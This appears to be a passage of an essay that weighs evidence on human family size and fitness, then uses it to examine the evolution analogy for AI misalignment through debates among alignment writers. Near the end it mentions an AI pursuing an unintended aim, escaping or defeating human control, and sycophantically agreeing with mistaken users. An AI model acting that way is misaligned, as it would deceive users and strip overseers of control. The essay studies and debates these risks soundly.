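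The founders lived long before the demographic transition, so this is not a test of modern small families. Their later descendants did go through the transition, however, and no delayed penalty for large families had appeared by the end of the study period. About a quarter of the people born in the parishes moved away, and Young and colleagues could not count the descendants they had elsewhere. This would distort the result if people from small families were more likely to leave and then had unusually many children.

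The claim can be proved wrong only if it specifies a number of generations. Otherwise, a defender can answer any contrary result by asking for one more. Most of the Uppsala group's great-grandchildren alive in 2009 were under 16, and they will have finished having children by the early 2050s. Researchers could test sooner whether family size is the cause. They could compare firstborns whose mothers next had twins with firstborns whose mothers next had a single baby, and count the firstborns' grandchildren. *Fertility rates across generations in twins and singletons* used registers large enough for this, which link more than 1.2 million Finns, born between 1945 and 1957, to their mothers, children and grandchildren.

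Welfare states may also hide the benefit of small families, because they allow parents with few resources to raise large ones, so extra wealth makes less difference. Goodman and colleagues expect family size to affect schooling and income more strongly in countries with less support than Sweden. They did not find that it affects births in Sweden, and their evidence from elsewhere was similar. The United States gives families far less support than Sweden does, yet large families left the most grandchildren in Albuquerque. The Uppsala group also grew up before Sweden had built most of its welfare state, and those from small families still had no more children than the rest.

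A shared idea of the right family size could also hide the benefit. In their American survey, Stulp and colleagues found about twice as many two-child families among white people as there would be if everyone had children at random at the same average rate, which they interpret as a sign of a social norm. Where most couples want two children, a rich couple has little reason to use its money to raise a fourth.

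Researchers can test both explanations by comparing countries or regions with different welfare benefits and norms, or by following families through a reform. If wealthy people from small families had many more children where support was weak, that would strongly support the reply, but it wouldn't show that small families leave more descendants today. Fitness depends on the conditions people actually live in, so an advantage that a welfare state or a norm cancels gives Lena and Jonas no extra descendants in Hamburg.

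The last reply is that a rare catastrophe may favour the wealthy, as in Boone and Kessler's model. If Lena and Jonas's descendants and the neighbours' have equally many children per head, the neighbours' line stays twice as large, and a single catastrophe could make the two lines equal if twice as large a share of the smaller one survived. If Lena and Jonas's descendants instead kept to two children per couple and the neighbours' to four, the neighbours' line would be 16 times as large by the fourth generation. A catastrophe would then have to kill about 94 per cent of the larger line to make the two equal, even if everyone in the smaller one survived.

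Registers that cover past famines and epidemics can show how much protection wealth gave. The Skellefteå family lines lived through the 1918 influenza, and the highest-status group still had a raised risk of leaving no descendants, although one epidemic in one region is weak evidence. Such records could refute the claim that wealth protects family lines in catastrophes, but only if its defenders specify how often catastrophes happen and how many rich and poor people they kill. Otherwise, defenders can always appeal to a disaster that has not happened yet.

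## Does the adaptive reading clear human drives of failing their objective?

Small families left fewer descendants in Uppsala and Albuquerque, so on present evidence the lineage claim does not show that the drives behind small families achieve their objective. Better evidence could change that conclusion, but it would not settle a dispute among people who write about AI safety, because much of their disagreement is about what people are trying to do rather than how many descendants they leave.

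### Why AI researchers argue about human fertility

Developers train an AI system by choosing a measure of success, such as how well it predicts text or how highly users rate its answers. A procedure called *gradient descent* then adjusts the system's billions of numbers in small steps to improve its score. Developers do not specify what the finished system will pursue. Natural selection, whose measure was fitness, produced people who pursue sex, status and their children's happiness. Training an AI towards a goal may likewise produce a system that pursues something else that was only correlated with the goal during training.

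In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022), Nate Soares defended the human half of this comparison. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. He hoped everyone could agree that people do not literally optimize for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. More contentiously, he claimed that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

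Soares imagined someone offering to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that does the same job better, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. A person who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also thought that if children swapped their genomes for silicon, most parents would go on loving them rather than feel that nearly everything of value was gone. People can therefore care deeply about their children without maximizing fitness.

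### Tekofsky's reply and the answers to it

In the comments on Soares's post, Shoshannah Tekofsky objected that she knew people, mostly women, who made every major decision with the quality and quantity of their offspring in mind. Some lost part of their reproductive years waiting for a fitter partner. Others first improved their own health or circumstances so that their children would have better lives. She thought quality could increase quantity in the long run, because overburdened parents make bad homes and children from bad homes seem less likely to have children themselves.

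She granted that such people are a small minority, and attributed this to the speed of change. Sex drive reliably led to children until birth control arrived, and selection has had only a few generations to act since then. She called humans "mediocre IGF maximizers" in an unusually fast-changing environment, and expected people who want children for their own sake to become the majority. Her position combines an informal version of the lineage claim with the mismatch claim.

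A commenter called tailcalled answered that society invests far more in quality than fitness warrants, since children are now so safe that keeping them alive takes little effort. Tailcalled added that further investment, if it helps fitness at all, probably does so by persuading children to pursue fitness too. Tekofsky partly agreed. She suspected that many parents who say they are choosing quality just don't want more children, given what raising them now takes, and that quality is the more respectable reason to give.

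Rob Bensinger doubted that happier and wealthier children have more offspring, since richer countries have lower birth rates. He suggested that the best strategy for maximizing fitness might be to have many poor children with few options. Even if it isn't, he argued, parents who were really maximizing fitness would seriously consider it and feel strongly tempted, and it would be very strange for them to react with revulsion. This last point holds whatever the registers show about descendants.

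Tekofsky replied that parents might still be optimizing for fitness, but badly, because they overestimate how much quality helps it. She also suggested that wealthy parents might put everything into one or two children for a small chance that they join the few Dutch families who have been rich since the Golden Age, four centuries ago. But this would help fitness only if such fortunes led to more descendants, and even in the royal houses that Mueller studied, the people with the most children had the most descendants.

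A woman has far more eggs than she could ever carry to term, and Ben Pace guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children if surrogates carried them. He argued that fitness maximizers would have done this as soon as the technology allowed. He thought people look more like "adaptation-executors", who act on many separate evolved likings without combining them into a single goal of fitness. Tekofsky replied that a woman who tried this would face a severe backlash, and that other people might shun her children.

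Thomas Kwa observed that the average woman who wants to raise high-quality children does not try to teach them to maximize fitness (his comment evidently omits a "not"). She also does not donate eggs or get her male relatives to donate sperm. Backlash hardly explains the lack of such teaching, because parents can talk to their children in private without penalty. In response to Tekofsky's appeal to future generations, Kwa argued that further selection might eventually produce a majority who do aim at fitness, but an AI with the wrong aim may not undergo further selection.

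### Why Tekofsky changed her mind

Tekofsky expanded her reply into an essay arguing that some humans are fitness maximizers. She later withdrew that thesis and added *Deprecated* to the start of the title.

The essay replaced Soares's offer with a choice of pills, including one that makes healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting. Tekofsky expected most people to take at least one, and concluded that people who refused Soares's offer were put off by the brain surgery. One reader said he would take the food pill because he was trying to lose weight and wanted a longer, more pleasant life. The pill might well raise his reproductive fitness, but he had not thought of having more children as a reason to take it.

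She also brought up a fertility doctor who had secretly used his own sperm. The commenter Gwern replied that none of the doctors in such cases appeared to have spent any money on having more children. A doctor can save a few million dollars over a career, enough to pay for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Gwern argued that ordinary human incompetence was no excuse, since the doctors only had to pay someone. Tekofsky said this comment helped to change her mind.

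Tekofsky based part of her case on her first pregnancy, when she began to feel like one part of an organism that spans generations, and its needs came to seem more important than her own. Another commenter answered that a fitness maximizer would have had this concern before the pregnancy, and would have extended it to cousins in proportion to shared genes. A cousin shares on average an eighth of a person's genes through recent common ancestors, compared with a half for a child. A concern that begins with pregnancy looks more like a mother's love, which selection favoured because it raised fitness, though fitness need not be the mother's own reason for it.

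In her note of withdrawal, Tekofsky explained that she had used *optimizer* in its everyday sense, mixed with an inner feeling of optimizing. In that everyday sense, a student who works all week but spends one evening with a partner is still optimizing for grades. A strict optimizer picks whatever yields the most of one quantity, regardless of other concerns. She also credited Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, in which he points out that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms.

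Her concession is about more than a word, even though no human being could meet the strict standard for any goal. One of the replies offered a standard that people of limited intelligence and energy could meet, which is to keep searching for new ways to get much more of the quantity. Hardly anyone does this for copies of their genes, though many people do it for money or status.

### Outcome and motive

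The exchange mixes two questions: whether having few children raises fitness, and whether people have few children because it raises fitness. Here "because" refers to what guides their decision, not to the evolutionary history of their desires. The answers can differ. As a commenter on *Deprecated* pointed out, a chess program may choose every move to win and still lose to a better program. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four possible accounts of why Lena and Jonas stopped at two children.

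| | They aim at fitness | They aim at something else, such as their children's schooling |
|---|---|---|
| **Two children leave the most descendants** | Successful maximizers | People whose drives serve fitness under present conditions |
| **More children would leave more descendants** | Mistaken maximizers | People whose drives no longer serve fitness |

Successful maximizers would have worked out that two well-endowed children lead to more great-grandchildren than five poorer ones, and stopped at two for that reason. Biologists who defend the lineage claim do not need to assume that anyone reasons this way. Grafen's theorem, for example, is about women who act *as if* they were maximizing reproductive value, whatever they are actually thinking.

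If having two children does leave the most descendants, but Lena and Jonas care only about tuition and a quiet house, their drives promote their fitness even though fitness isn't what they want. The same was true of forager parents in Kaplan's theory, who fed and trained their children out of affection and concern.

On Tekofsky's original view, many modern parents are *mistaken maximizers*, who want descendants but either overrate what schooling does for them or know better and are too afraid to act. The mismatch claim puts Lena and Jonas in the remaining box. The register data suggest that the row is right, and the comments on Soares's post give good reasons to think the column is too.

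If Swedish registers had shown twice as many great-grandchildren for small families as for large ones, the lineage claim would be true, the drives behind small families would serve fitness, and Lena and Jonas would move up a row. But they would still have made the same decision for the same reasons, so they would not move into the left-hand column.

It would not even show that they were leaving as many descendants as they could. Jonas could donate sperm, and other couples would raise the children at their own expense. If he had 25 children this way, he would have 27 instead of two. Suppose the 25 had as many children each as the two at home. Without the donations, those two would each need to have 13.5 times as many children to give him the same number of grandchildren. The lineage claim justifies a small family by the limits on what parents can spend, but the children from his donations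 would cost Jonas almost nothing.

In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight describes sperm donation as easily the best reproductive strategy now available, and mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children. Few men could match him, because sperm banks turn many applicants away. But if men were trying to maximize their fitness, they would pay to donate, and instead the banks pay them.

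For the AI argument, motive matters more than outcome. A developer who sees a system behave well in every test knows that it belongs in the top row of the table, but not whether it aims at what the developer intended or at something that happens to coincide with it. The difference appears only when conditions change.

### Would parents change course?

Researchers could test parents' motives by changing how many descendants they expect to have. They could recruit couples who plan to stop at two for their children's sake, and ask how many grandchildren they would expect from two children and from four. Half the couples, chosen at random, would then learn about the Uppsala results, while the others read something unrelated. Couples who were limiting their families in order to have more descendants should, if they believe the results, plan more births or spend less on schooling, while couples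 who cared about the schooling itself should keep their original plans.

Couples who carried on might be too old, too tired or too short of money to change, and Tekofsky would still have counted them as optimizers. So the study should include decisions that are easy to change. For example, parents could say how they would divide an inheritance between a daughter who would have two more children if she could afford them and a son who wants none. Parents who cared only about fitness would leave everything to the daughter, so an equal split would be evidence against fitness as the motive.

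Couples who did change course might want grandchildren who visit rather than fitness itself. Offering them genetic descendants they would never meet would help separate the two motives. A niece shares on average a quarter of a person's genes through recent ancestors, half as many as a child, so parents who aimed at fitness would also give up one child for three additional nieces. Bensinger suggested a harsher test, looking for cases where making children less happy or less stable would increase their expected number of offspring. Parents who want only to maximize their descendants should be willing to do this.

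Everyday life provides a weak version of this experiment. In Kaplan's American survey, the most educated women had the fewest children. Education may not have been the cause, but parents who wanted descendants above all would at least worry that a doctorate might leave their daughter with fewer children before they paid for it, whereas parents usually worry about the cost and whether she will find a job.

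### A drive that keeps going after the link breaks

Kaplan's theory of embodied capital shows how an aim other than fitness could go unnoticed for thousands of generations. Suppose some of the parents in the earlier example, who have 24 units to spend, want to maximize their children's combined income, and others want to maximize their number of grandchildren. The table shows how many children each kind would have.

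| | Foragers: income is food, and the gains from training stop early | Wage economy: income is money, and the gains from training continue |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who maximize their children's income | 4 | 2 |
| Parents who maximize grandchildren | 4 | 6 |

Among foragers, the two kinds of parent behave identically, so selection cannot favour one over the other. In the wage economy, where income no longer affects how many children people have, the parents who maximize income have a third as many grandchildren as the others.

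Writers on AI usually illustrate this kind of failure with contraception, which lets people have sex without having children. Kaplan's case is subtler because the drive concerns children themselves and still works as well as ever. The better parents judge the labour market, the more effectively they pursue a substitute for fitness. An AI could fail in the same way, by steadily improving at something that was once closely linked to its intended goal but no longer is.

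Kaplan's account of fertility may be incomplete, but the example requires only that two aims lead to the same behaviour until conditions change.

### Defences that change the objective

Other writers defend human drives without claiming that small families leave more descendants. Some question whether fitness was the objective, and others measure fitness differently.

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that selection acts on particular traits and that the traits it favours keep changing. He imagines someone breeding moths for a light colour, who lets all of the lightest moths breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. For every copy in the parents' generation, the light version of the colour gene then leaves 45 copies and the dark version leaves 32.5. The breeder is selecting for lightness rather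 than fitness, and these fitness figures measure how strong that selection is. In the same way, selection gave people desires to have sex, to have children and to care for them, and people still act on all three.

Sotala also denies that contraception disrupted human drives. People have always had ways to limit families, including infanticide and neglect, and foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. If modern life resembles foraging, people are responding to it as foragers did, by having small families. That may describe the psychology correctly, but foragers limited their families where food was short and many children died, and even among the !Kung, researchers found no lower survival in larger families. The desires Sotala lists may be intact while producing far fewer descendants relative to the number people could have.

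Dynomight reaches a similar view by scoring how strongly modern people pursue seven evolved goals, using openly invented scores from 0 to 10. Status gets 10, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average is 8.2. By these scores, people still pursue the individual goals, but the goals together fail to maximize reproduction, since none of them leads people to donate to sperm banks. Dynomight also allows the opposite conclusion, because birth control could have ended reproduction altogether, yet people still go through difficult fertility treatment to have children.

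In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell measures success by counting copies of genes, and finds humans more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence made creatures abandon reproduction, the fossil record should contain species that died out soon after becoming intelligent.

The main reply to Cannell was that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not genes that increase the total. The commenter TekhneMakre described a gene that helps its carriers but harms everyone. Suppose carriers always leave 10 per cent more offspring than other people, while everyone's reproduction falls by up to 30 per cent as the gene spreads. Once the gene has taken over, the average parent, who used to leave one offspring, leaves 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, so selection has made the population shrink by almost a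 quarter in each generation. Cannell answered that competition between groups would hold such genes back, and that humans are not a failure by any sensible measure.

Both sides could be right, since a species can flourish while most of its members pursue other goals. But we can learn little from Cannell's measure about Lena and Jonas, who have fewer children than they could. Births worldwide have also since fallen to about replacement level or below.

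Katja Grace goes further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* She proposes that selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks and ideas as well as genes. Humanity may one day spread to other galaxies, and would then be doing extremely well by that standard. One reply called this group selection under another name. Another pointed out that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so a species that achieves them need not share the aim it was selected for. Likewise, an AI trained to help people could last a billion years without helping them.

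### Is evolution a fair model of AI training?

Even if human drives have failed their objective, an AI's drives won't necessarily fail theirs. Quintin Pope argued in the comments on Soares's post that people's indifference to fitness has causes specific to evolution. Selection changes genes, and genes build a brain with certain rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food. The brain then learns its values over a lifetime, and selection cannot correct them directly. Selection also could not favour rewards that led people to value inclusive fitness, because ancestral people had no such concept. Gradient descent, however, adjusts learned values directly, and an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still being trained.

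In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope adds that each generation learns afresh, so people in modern cities are not ancestral people moved to a new setting. Lena and a forager are the results of two separate training runs in different environments, so their different behaviour does not show how one trained system would act if its surroundings changed.

James Payor replied to Pope that gradient descent, like natural selection, responds only to a system's results and not to how the system gets them. It finds small changes that improve the score, and there is no separate set of values for it to work on. He also thought that ancestral people did have a sense of how numerous their descendants were and how powerful their family was. Pope answered that these ideas are related to fitness but not the same as it, and that people today do tend to value them more than fitness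 itself.

The argument reached a wider public in September 2025 with Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. According to Robin Hanson's paraphrase in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the book draws on evolution to argue that knowing that selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in new conditions. On this view, nobody could easily have predicted that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception, and nobody can predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.

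Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book offers almost no evidence from real AI systems for this. They also make a version of Pope's point about the two levels, arguing that the genome contains none of what an organism learns during its life, so selection can shape motives only coarsely, whereas gradient descent controls every parameter. They consider learning in the human brain a closer parallel to gradient descent. For example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

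These objections do limit what we can learn about AI from falling birth rates. Human fertility shows that selection on one measure can produce minds that pursue another, but we can't use it to estimate how often gradient descent will do the same. The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* takes roughly this position. It accepts that evolution and gradient descent can both instil values that are useful for a time and later prove misaligned, but argues that the details of each process restrict which misaligned values can result.

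Control over every parameter does not remove the difficulty in the forager example, though. If two aims lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they get the same score, however finely the procedure adjusts the network. Unlike selection, developers can invent situations in which the two aims conflict and train on those.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers cannot test in advance the most important situation, in which an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can notice problems and correct them. This disagreement is about how AI will develop, so data on how many grandchildren people have are not relevant to it.

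*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect AI systems to have a drive to dominate. Organisms evolved that drive because they competed for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. The paper describes sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and confirm unrealistic beliefs, as a greater concern. Barnett and colleagues also count sycophancy among the most plausible risks.

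Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends only on AI having an aim that differs from the intended one, not on it having an instinct for dominance. Sycophancy may be a small example. Pleasing users usually goes together with helping them, as raising a capable child once went together with having many grandchildren. But when a user is badly mistaken, a system that aims to please will agree, even though agreeing doesn't help the user.
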